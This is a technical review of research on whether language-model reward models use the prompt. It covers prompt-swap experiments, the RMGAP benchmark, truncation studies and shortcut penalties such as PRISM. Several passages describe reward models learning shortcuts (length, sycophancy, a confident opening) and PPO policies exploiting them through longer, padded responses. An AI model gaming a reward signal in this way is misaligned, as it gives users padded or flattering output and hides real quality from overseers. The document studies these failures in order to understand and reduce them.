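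When the context was a one-sentence criterion, all nine models tested scored between 49% and 52% without it. The table compares Mistral RM, an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, before and after further training on a mix of these records and ordinary preference data. It also gives results on Preference Bench, an older data set that supplies a context with each pair but doesn't reverse the labels.

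| Model | Reversed labels, no context | Reversed labels, with context | Preference Bench, no context | Preference Bench, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM | 51.0% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| After further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

Although each Preference Bench record includes a context, the models do nearly as well without it, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model uses the context. The "no context" models still had the prompt, however, so these results don't show how much the models used it.

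Mao and colleagues built reversed labels with less effort, and the result was less encouraging. They took half of SHP, a public preference data set, and added a second copy of each record with the label reversed and a sentence appended to the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the judge had chosen the longer one, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A reward model with 1 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way on the mixture, averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original records alone. They estimated that the response-only part dominated the gaps and favoured the responses that the judges had originally rejected.

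Predicting the reversed labels requires both the response's length and the appended sentence, because the longer response wins in some reversed records and the shorter one in others. The paper's explanation, that the model overfits to length because length alone predicts these labels, is therefore incomplete. The appended sentence has only two versions, so the matching part, m, can fit every reversed record by linking each version to response length and ignoring the rest of the prompt. Conflicting labels stop g from fitting the data by itself, but they don't determine how much of the prompt m uses.

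### How the prompt can reach the gap

Concatenating the prompt and response lets the reward include a part that depends on how well they match. In a decoder, causal attention stops each token from attending to later ones, so the prompt has the same hidden states for both responses. Wang and Hegde (2024) use this to save computation in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*. They process the prompt once, followed by both responses, and block the rejected response from attending to the chosen one. This sped up training by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 without affecting convergence. They trained policies directly on preference pairs, but the prompt's hidden states are also the same for both responses in a decoder-based reward model.

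The prompt can therefore affect the gap only where response tokens attend to it. At each response position, the network compares a query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the information stored at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys closely match the query. The prompt's keys and stored information are the same for both responses, but the queries differ, so the network can draw different information from the same prompt for each response.

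A model could attend heavily to the prompt and still rank responses without using it. If the response positions gave the prompt no weight, the score would be g(y), apart from small effects of where the response starts in the sequence. If they do carry information about the prompt to the last token, but the hidden state there is just a prompt component plus a response component, the linear head turns it into c(x) + g(y). The c(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. The prompt affects the gap between the scores only if the network computes something about how the prompt and response relate, such as whether the response is in the language the prompt asked for.

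In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, every position draws on the whole sequence, so the hidden states at the prompt's positions also depend on the response and can differ between the two sequences. This gives the network more places to relate the prompt to the response, but it doesn't remove the weakness in the loss. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt still cancels, and scores that depend only on the response can still fit pairs that occur with one prompt.

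*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) examined attention in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zang divided each test sequence, prompt and response together, into ten equal parts. Attention built up steadily along the sequences the model judged correctly, but jumped in the later parts of those it misjudged. When Zang masked progressively more of each sequence from the front, accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was masked, then dropped sharply.

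Masking a sequence from the front removes the whole prompt before any of the response. Wang and Hegde report that the median ratio of prompt length to response length in HH-RLHF is 2.15, so a typical prompt takes up about the first 68% of the sequence. In a typical pair, masking had therefore removed the whole prompt before the model's accuracy fell sharply. This is consistent with the model relying mainly on the response, although prompt lengths vary and partly masked text is unlike the training data.

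Causal attention blocks only later tokens, so every response token can attend to the entire prompt. Zang attributes the neglect of the prompt to causal attention, claiming that it prevents interaction with preceding tokens, but the mask can't explain the neglect because it leaves those tokens available.

The proposed remedy, interaction distillation, adds a term to the loss that moves the reward model's attention patterns closer to those of a smaller bidirectional model. This teacher model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it reads the chosen and rejected sequences together. Zang trained one policy with the resulting reward model and another with a plain Bradley-Terry reward model, then used GPT-4o to compare their responses. Excluding ties, the policy trained with interaction distillation won 61% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness.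 The average win rate fell by 8.3 points when the new term left out attention within each sequence, and by 2.4 points when it left out attention between the two sequences.

Zang concludes that attending to the prompt matters more than comparing the responses token by token. The ablation doesn't isolate attention to the prompt, though, because within a sequence, response tokens also attend to other response tokens. The remedy keeps the causal mask when the model scores a response, so the gains show that training can improve a decoder's attention without changing its architecture.

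### What favours using the prompt

A reward model can therefore reach a low loss while ignoring the prompt. Mao and colleagues swapped prompts to examine whether trained models actually do this, and found that one model's reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

The list of scores in the proof is also unlike a real reward model because it has no score for a new response. When training passes over the data only once, every pair is new to the model, so the loss can fall only through features that carry over from one pair to the next. Response-only features can carry over, and many are legitimate. A claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong whatever the user asked, and judges generally prefer clear writing and working code. Many responses also restate the question, which lets the model infer part of the prompt from the response. But a scorer limited to such features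 would make mistakes on pairs where the right choice depends on details that appear only in the prompt.

Predicting a token well requires relating it to the preceding text, so a pretrained language model's hidden states at the response already contain features that reflect how the response relates to the prompt. Reward training can then increase the weight on any of these features that separate chosen from rejected responses. The results of Pitis and colleagues are consistent with this. Mistral RM reached 86.7% on the reversed labels before any training on those labels, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 67.9% as a judge, without instruction tuning or reward training.

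However, these abilities were unreliable. Pitis and colleagues also added a context to the Preference Bench pairs that called for nonsensical responses and random ratings. A model that followed this context would match the original labels about half the time, but Mistral RM matched them in 81% of cases.

The response-only part can also slow the learning of m. Mao and colleagues point out that an ordinary update is only sure to raise the sum of the two gaps, so either one can stay still or shrink. How much g gets in the way depends on how well it predicts the labels. Suppose that a shortcut such as length favours the chosen response in a share q of the pairs, and the model has fitted this shortcut as well as it can. Pairs that follow the shortcut then have a weight of 1 − q and those that contradict it a weight of q, so the average is

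q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Before training, the average weight is 0.5. If a matching feature favours the chosen response equally in every pair, the gradient that drives the learning of m is proportional to this average. With a shortcut that is right 80% of the time, the average falls to 0.32, so the gradient is 64% of its original size. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the average falls to 0.02 and the gradient to 4% of its original size, which almost stops the learning of m.

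The other influence is how often the labels depend on whether the response fits the prompt. Using the prompt helps most clearly when the rejected response is off-topic, because the same text might be excellent under another prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, offer indirect evidence that such pairs are uncommon. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the response reflects the prompt. On 300 pairs, split equally between helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the decoder scored the chosen response above a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases, but it separated chosen from rejected responses at about chance.

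This suggests that both responses in an ordinary pair are usually about equally on topic. It also fits poorly with Lu and colleagues' assumption that chosen responses mostly capture the prompt's intention better. But the measure may be too coarse to show how often the prompt matters. The decoder could still reconstruct the prompt accurately from a response that breaks a word limit, and Lu and colleagues note that a safe refusal can appear off-topic next to a harmful but direct answer. In both cases the right choice depends on the prompt, but the decoder could fail to distinguish the responses or favour the wrong one.

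## Do trained reward models ignore the prompt?

Two groups of researchers have scored responses under prompts they weren't written for, and their results appear to conflict. Mao and colleagues found that the reward gap between two responses tended to stay about the same, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the score of a single response usually fell a lot.

### Swapping the prompt under a pair

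Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, on preference pairs from two of its training data sets. They computed each pair's reward gap under its own prompt, then under other prompts picked at random from the same data. On both data sets, the new gaps were centred on the original ones.

The decomposition of the score shows why this points to the response-only part. Under another prompt x′, the gap is

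[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)] + [m(x′, y⁺) − m(x′, y⁻)].

Over many prompts, the second bracket averages about zero, because m averages zero for each response by definition. That leaves only the gap in g. If this equals the original gap, the matching part contributed little under the pair's own prompt. The second bracket is near zero only on average, so a single wrong prompt can still widen or narrow a particular gap.

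Mao and colleagues call the consequences for new combinations of prompt and response "catastrophic", but they support this with an illustrative example, not a measurement. They also tested only one public model, on pairs from its own training data, and its reward gaps might depend more on the prompt when the pairs are new. The test also can't show that the Bradley-Terry loss causes the behaviour, because the model's developers may have used a different objective, and their choice of data could have had the same effect.

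### Scoring one response under several prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their prompt swaps as part of a larger study of how to select training data. They used the validation set of HelpSteer2, which has 519 prompts, each with two responses that people rated for helpfulness. They scored every response under its own prompt and under four other prompts drawn at random.

The mismatch penalty in the table is the average fall in score, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. Match accuracy is the share of responses that score higher with their own prompt than with any of the four wrong prompts. Guessing would give 20%. All six reward models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters.

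| Reward model | Trained on | Penalty, random prompts | Match accuracy, random prompts | Penalty, related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | preference pairs | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | preference pairs | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | preference pairs | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
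| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

The results were similar on HelpSteer, an older set with four rated responses per prompt. Penalties there ranged from 1.19 to 3.95 across 13 models, including three generative judges, and match accuracy ranged from 86% to 99%. Tulu-3 had the smallest penalty on both sets. But the two Skywork models were also trained on preference pairs, and their penalties were about as large as those of models trained on ratings. Training on pairs therefore doesn't necessarily make a model ignore the prompt.

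When a response y moves from its own prompt x to another prompt x′, its score falls by

r(x, y) − r(x′, y) = [c(x) − c(x′)] + [m(x, y) − m(x′, y)].

The response-only part cancels because the response is the same. The differences in c can be large for a single swap, but they average out when the wrong prompts come from the same set as the right ones. The average penalty therefore measures the matching part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by replacing every response with a stock sentence thanking the user for the question. The original prompt then gave the highest score 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance. They also fitted the scores with separate terms for the prompt, the response and the match between them. The match term was the largest, 4 to 18 times as large as the response term.

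Most of the wrong prompts in this test are on unrelated subjects, so a model could do well just by checking whether the response is on topic. For a harder test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write three related prompts for each original, each with a different request. The penalties fell to between 1.1 and 2.6 standard deviations, but for Tulu-3 the penalty stayed the same, so answering a related prompt lowered the score as much as answering an unrelated one.

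They also tried three kinds of altered prompt on up to 199 single-turn conversations. A prompt set in a different domain lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.4 standard deviations. A broader question that contained the original lowered them by 0.7 to 1.2, and 90% to 95% of responses scored higher with the original prompt. A question that covered only part of the original lowered them by a similar amount on average, 0.7 to 1.3, but only 69% to 79% of responses scored higher with the original. The remaining cases are hard to call errors, since a full answer to a question also answers part of it.

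Rewording the prompt without changing the task had little effect on scores. Across three paraphrases of each prompt, the wording accounted for between 1% and 5% of the variation.

The size of the penalty also depends on how the test formats its input. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end-of-sequence marker, the penalty shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that have one, and by 0.57, about half its original size, in the fifth, Tulu-3. Removing the start marker changed the penalties by at most 0.12. A likely reason is that without the end marker, the score comes from a position that training never used, and Nikulkov found scores from such positions nearly useless. A prompt swap that leaves out the end marker can therefore make a model look much less sensitive to the prompt than it is in normal use.

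The penalty also depends on which of the model's outputs is used. The table uses ArmoRM's score for helpfulness, one of several attributes the model predicts, and that score had a penalty of 3.6. The combined score, which the published benchmarks use, had a penalty of 2.3.

### Does the loss make the difference?

Public reward models differ in data and base model as well as loss, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared losses more directly by training reward models on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows the average penalty under random wrong prompts.

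| Training objective | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: predict each response's rating | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin set by the ratings | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Regression on 1 for chosen, 0 for rejected | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The plain Bradley-Terry models had smaller penalties than the rating regression at both sizes. At 0.6 billion parameters, they also had lower match accuracy, 87% to 92% across seeds compared with 95% to 97% for the regression. The last two rows suggest that the detail in the labels matters more than the form of the loss. Adding the ratings to the Bradley-Terry loss made up most of the difference. Removing them from the regression lowered its penalty to the Bradley-Terry level in the larger model and far below it in the smaller one.

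Within-prompt accuracy did not show this. At the larger size, the two regressions and the plain Bradley-Terry model each ranked 74.5% to 75.3% of held-out pairs correctly, although their penalties ranged from 2.0 to 2.8.

Differences in training complicate the comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned the regression and Bradley-Terry settings separately, and at the smaller model size they trained the regression for two passes over the data and the Bradley-Terry model for one. The unit of measurement also puts Bradley-Terry at a disadvantage. The standard deviation of the scores includes differences between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain, and a larger standard deviation makes the same fall look smaller. With 1.7 billion parameters, differences between prompts made up about 55% of the variance for Bradley-Terry and 33% for the rating regression. By a rough calculation,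 using only the spread within prompts as the unit would raise the Bradley-Terry figure from 2.0 to about 3.0 and the regression figure from 2.8 to about 3.4, which would narrow the gap but leave Bradley-Terry behind.

### When both scores fall together

A large fall in single scores is compatible with an unchanged gap. The change in the gap when the prompt changes from x to x′ is the fall in the chosen response's score minus the fall in the rejected response's score:

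[r(x, y⁺) − r(x′, y⁺)] − [r(x, y⁻) − r(x′, y⁻)].

If a wrong prompt lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. This could easily happen with an ordinary pair, because the two responses tend to be equally on topic and would be equally off topic under an unrelated prompt.

A hypothetical scorer gives a response 4 points for being on topic and, whatever the prompt, scores "Canberra." 2 points higher than "Sydney."

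| Prompt | Canberra. | Sydney. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Translate "good morning" into French. | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Which Australian city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both scores fall by 4 points under the translation request, so this scorer would have a large mismatch penalty. The gap between the scores never changes, so it would also produce the result of Mao and colleagues. It gets the last question wrong even though it can distinguish on-topic responses from off-topic ones. Its matching part is large but is the same for both responses, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

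This removes the logical conflict between the two studies. We can only infer that it explains their results, because the studies used different models and data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected scores that allow a partial check. For responses to the same HelpSteer prompt, they measured how steeply a model's score rises with the human rating, in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of rating. The ratings always refer to the original prompt, so if swapping the prompt left the score gaps unchanged, the slopes would stay the same too.

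| Reward model | Own prompt | One fixed instruction | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

All the slopes shrank by at least half. Under random wrong prompts, three became negative, so the responses people had rated higher now tended to score lower. Perhaps the better responses address their own prompt more specifically, which makes them more obviously wrong under another.

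The slopes shrank about as much when every response had the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", as when each had a random prompt. Differences between the random prompts may have added noise to the slopes, but they can't explain the shrinkage under the fixed instruction. A change in the spread of the scores could also shrink a slope, but it couldn't turn a positive slope negative.

In most of these models, the prompt affects the gap, so a common fall in both scores can't be the full explanation. Tulu-3 comes closest to what Mao and colleagues saw. On HelpSteer2, random wrong prompts only reduced its slope from 0.30 to 0.23, while they reduced the other five models' slopes by about two thirds or more. The contrast with QRM-Llama3-8B could come from the model itself or from testing it on its own training pairs. Running both tests on the same model and the same new pairs would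 separate these explanations.

### Which of two off-topic responses should win?

The weakness of all these swaps is that nobody has labelled the new combinations. Neither "Canberra." nor "Sydney." translates "good morning", so a gap of zero would be reasonable. Keeping the original gap can also be reasonable, for instance when one of the responses is insulting or makes a false claim. An unchanged gap is therefore not necessarily an error, and a changed gap doesn't show that the model has used the prompt correctly.

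A test with a right answer needs prompts that reverse the preference, like the question about the Olympics. The context-dependent pairs of Pitis and colleagues work this way. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extends the idea to 1,097 sets of four responses, where each response has a prompt for which it should beat the other three.

They began with existing prompts for chat, writing, mathematics and coding, and safety. For each prompt, language models from a pool of seven wrote four responses in different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale, and any two of the four styles differed by a total of at least eight levels across the five scales.

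A language model then read all four responses together and wrote a new prompt to suit each one. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per set.

In this design, the baselines for a model that ignores the prompt are exactly 25% for best-of-four accuracy and 50% for pairwise accuracy. Such a model ranks the four responses in the same order every time, so its top-ranked response is right under only one of the four prompts. For any two responses, its ranking is right under one response's prompt and wrong under the other's. Checking whether a response matches the prompt's topic doesn't improve accuracy, because all four responses are on the same topic.

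Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. The table compares three that also appear in the prompt swaps by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random ones | RMGAP, pairwise | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |

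All three do better than a model that ignores the prompt, so their matching parts influence which response scores highest. But a model that almost always scores a response highest under its own prompt still picks the best-suited of four responses only about half the time. These models are much better at telling whether a response is on topic than at telling which of several on-topic responses the user asked for.

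Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had a pairwise accuracy of about 73% on both chat and safety, 68% on writing and 66% on reasoning. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code responses for correctness, so these should differ only in style. They suggest that derivations and programs can vary less in style, which makes the responses harder to tell apart.

The same model ranked all four responses identically under all three phrasings of a prompt in 58% of cases. A model that ignored the prompt would reach 100%, so high consistency means little without high accuracy. Rankings can change even though paraphrases barely move the scores, because a small movement is enough to reorder responses whose scores are close together.

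The errors on RMGAP can't all be due to the Bradley-Terry loss. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, read all four responses in one prompt and ranked them without a separate reward model. It reached 69.8% on pairs and 49.3% on best-of-four, almost the same as the best of the models trained to give scores. Its rankings were far less consistent, at 16%. When Zhou and Li used a version of Tulu-3 trained with direct preference optimization as a scorer, it reached only 55.4% on pairs, close to the baseline for a model that ignores the prompt.

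Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. A human reader might think two of the four responses suit a prompt about equally well. The prompts also state stylistic preferences that real users often leave out, so the accuracies may not hold for ordinary requests.

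### Removing the question

Deleting all or part of the prompt is another way to measure how much a model uses it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed everything before the user's last message from 163 multi-turn conversations. The final response's score changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in the 17 models they tested. The earlier turns clearly affect the score, but this doesn't show whether they make it more accurate.

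In mathematics, a reward model's choice can be checked against the correct answer. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. They repeated the selection with the question removed, then with the questions shuffled so that solutions were paired with the wrong ones. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they aren't Bradley-Terry preference models, but like those models they read the question and solution together.

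The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the reward model chose from eight solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model wrote the solutions for the first two rows, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote them for the last two. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the result.

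| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that these models mainly judge whether a solution is internally coherent. The first two rows are weak evidence, because selection adds only about 2 points even with the full input. In the last two rows it adds 10.4 and 8.2 points, and removing the question takes away 3.0 and 1.9 of those points, about a quarter of the benefit. Removing the first half of the solution has a similar effect, leaving these models at 32.2% and 30.8%.

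A reward model that keeps most of its accuracy without the question may still use the question when the input includes it. Worked solutions tend to repeat the problem's numbers and conditions, so the model can check the arithmetic and often infer the question from the solution alone.

The results with the wrong question are stronger evidence that the prompt matters. If the scores consisted only of a prompt-only part and a response-only part, putting the same wrong question in front of all eight solutions would not change which one was chosen. Instead, the benefit of selection disappeared in three of the four cases. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the eight solutions shared one wrong question. If each had its own, differences in c(x) between the questions could have scrambled the ranking even if the matching part had no effect.

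Another test by Xu and colleagues avoids much of this uncertainty. They kept the wording of each question but replaced its numbers with random ones, then measured how much the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores changed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the scores changed more than when the question was removed or replaced with a different one. A solution that uses the wrong numbers is wrong, and a model can only detect the mismatch by comparing the solution with the question. Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as further evidence that the model rewards consistency instead of understanding.

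## What goes wrong when the response alone decides?

A reward model can safely reward some features regardless of the prompt. Correct grammar improves a response to nearly every prompt, with rare exceptions such as a request for dialogue in broken English. But the right length depends on the prompt, since a tutorial needs to be longer than a one-line summary. A fixed preference for longer or shorter responses will therefore be wrong for some prompts, as will a fixed preference for or against headings, bullet points or a cheerful tone.

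Agreement with the user, often called sycophancy when it is excessive, can affect both g(y) and m(x, y). A phrase such as "You're absolutely right" can raise the score under any prompt, and that effect is part of g(y). But a reward model can also compare the response with the opinion in the prompt and reward a match. That preference is part of m(x, y), so a model that uses the prompt can still learn a shortcut.

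### How a correlation becomes a preference

Suppose the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in 80% of pairs. A scorer whose only input is which response is longer can rank 80% of the pairs correctly by always giving the longer one a higher score. Its loss is lowest when that score is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This gap lowers the loss to 0.500, from 0.693 when the scores are equal.

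A real reward model scores the two responses in separate passes, so it can't apply this rule directly and has to give higher scores to longer text in general. If the responses in a typical training pair differ by 100 tokens, a score that rises by 1.39 points per 100 tokens has about the same effect on the training pairs as the rule. Outside the training data, the same slope would put a response with 400 extra tokens 5.5 points ahead, even if no judge had ever compared responses that differed that much in length.

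Gradient descent also picks up such a feature early. Before training, every gap is about 0, so the loss weights every pair by 0.5. Since 80% of the pairs push the weight on length up and 20% push it down, the average push is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. A feature that records whether the response obeys a word limit might matter in only 1% of pairs. Even if it always favours the chosen response there, its average push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the two features differ by the same amount between responses, the first update changes the weight on length 60 times as much as the weight on the word-limit feature.

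The 80% figure doesn't reveal whether length is a merit. Judges might have a weakness for long responses whatever the prompt. Or 80% of the prompts might call for detail and 20% for brevity, with the judges right every time. In the second case, removing the length preference makes the scorer worse:

| Scorer | Prompts that call for detail | Prompts that call for brevity | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
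| Always prefers the longer response | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Ignores length | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the length that the prompt calls for | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real data probably mix the two cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues that tried two ways of weakening the link between score and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer response.

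### From the reward model to the policy

When scores correlate positively with length, best-of-N selects longer responses on average. If scores and lengths for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the selected response is on average ρ × M standard deviations longer than the mean, where M is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.0 standard deviations for 8 samples (M = 1.42) and 1.6 for 64 samples (M = 2.34).

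Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update makes long responses more common and the next samples come from the updated policy. Eventually the shortcut leads to over-optimisation, where the extra text is padding but the score still rises.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the role of response length from the preference data through the reward model to the policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three data sets: WebGPT, which contains human judgments of answers to general questions; Stack, which contains technical answers and their upvotes; and RLCD, which contains conversations where a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse responses.

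| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from grouping responses into 20-token ranges and measuring how much the score rose within each range. On WebGPT, the lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, so the 2% is imprecise, but a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model still gave only 15%. The Stack responses were close to the length limit from the start, so PPO had less room to lengthen them.

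The small imbalance in the labels doesn't explain the strong correlations. The longer response wins in 55.7% of pairs, so a model that judged only by which response is longer would do best with a reward gap of 0.23, which lowers the loss by less than 0.01. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero. When the model scored one response clearly higher, it was usually the longer one, even when the judge had chosen the shorter. They suggest that the model learns to rely on length from a small group of easy pairs and learns little from the rest.

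Balancing the data by dropping pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, at every size of length difference, had mixed results. On WebGPT the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original model had learned little besides length. On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote much shorter responses, averaging 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's responses 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

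The longer responses weren't necessarily worse. Language models acting as simulated judges preferred the PPO policies to the original models in 58% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD. The results therefore show that the policy exploited length, but not over-optimisation in the strict sense.

The reward models added little beyond a preference for length. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned score with a formula that only rewarded responses for being close to a target length, the win rates were 56%, 59% and 64%. The simulated judges' preference for longer responses can't explain all of this. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model gave longer text than the formula did (141 tokens versus 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetitive padding,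 so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

### How much the opening of a response reveals

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models need the whole response. They kept each prompt but cut both responses to their first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%, then trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the shortened pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent. People wrote the responses in SHP, and language models generated those in the other three sets.

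| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Models trained on half of each response did about as well on average as those trained on all of it, but accuracy in individual categories changed a lot. The improvement on RLHFlow came almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. On Skywork, cutting the responses to 40% of their length raised accuracy on reasoning by 11 points and lowered it on chat by 10. These changes make it risky to conclude that shorter training data are better.

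Nikulkov's reward models did badly halfway through a response. They had learned to give a score only at the end, whereas Qi and colleagues trained theirs to score the shortened text.

A short opening can contain a shortcut, such as a confident or friendly first sentence, but it can also contain real evidence of quality. The first words usually reveal whether the response refuses a harmful request, and an answer that starts with a mistake often continues with one. The cut also keeps the length shortcut, because half of a long response is longer than half of a short one. The experiment therefore shows that much of the information that predicts the labels comes early, but not how much of it reflects quality and how much reflects shortcuts. It also doesn't show whether the reward model used the prompt, which was complete in every run.

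UltraFeedback rates responses on four qualities, and separate tests on each suggest that a response's opening is more useful for judging some than others. With only the first 20% of each response, accuracy on truthfulness fell from 85% to 81%, while accuracy on instruction following fell from 91% to 74%. Checking whether a response follows an instruction often requires reading all of it, for example to see whether it covers every point in the request.

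Qi and colleagues also compared a model trained with direct preference optimization to the model it started from, and found that their predictions differed mainly over the first tokens of a response. They then trained policies on the shortened Skywork pairs. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first halves. Training on the first quarters brought no improvement. They warn that aligning a model on shortened data may raise its benchmark results while moving it away from human values, but they don't test this.

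### Penalising shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM that measures several surface features and penalises them together. Simple rules measure length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(d − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

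K measures how similar the two responses are in these features. It is 1 when they match and approaches 0 when they are far apart. Subtracting K pushes the model towards a slightly wider score gap on pairs where the shortcuts can't explain the choice. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores in a batch and each feature, so it penalises scores that correlate with any of the shortcuts.

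The first change is small. λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so K can change a pair's weight by at most 0.025. PRISM's list of features includes helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. If R treats helpfulness like the other features, R penalises the reward model for favouring helpful responses.

The 8-billion-parameter PRISM model scored 87.8 on RewardBench. Ye and colleagues report an average of 83.6 for the plain Bradley-Terry model, but its four category scores average 84.7, so PRISM's gain over it is 3.1 points. The best competing method scored 87.0.

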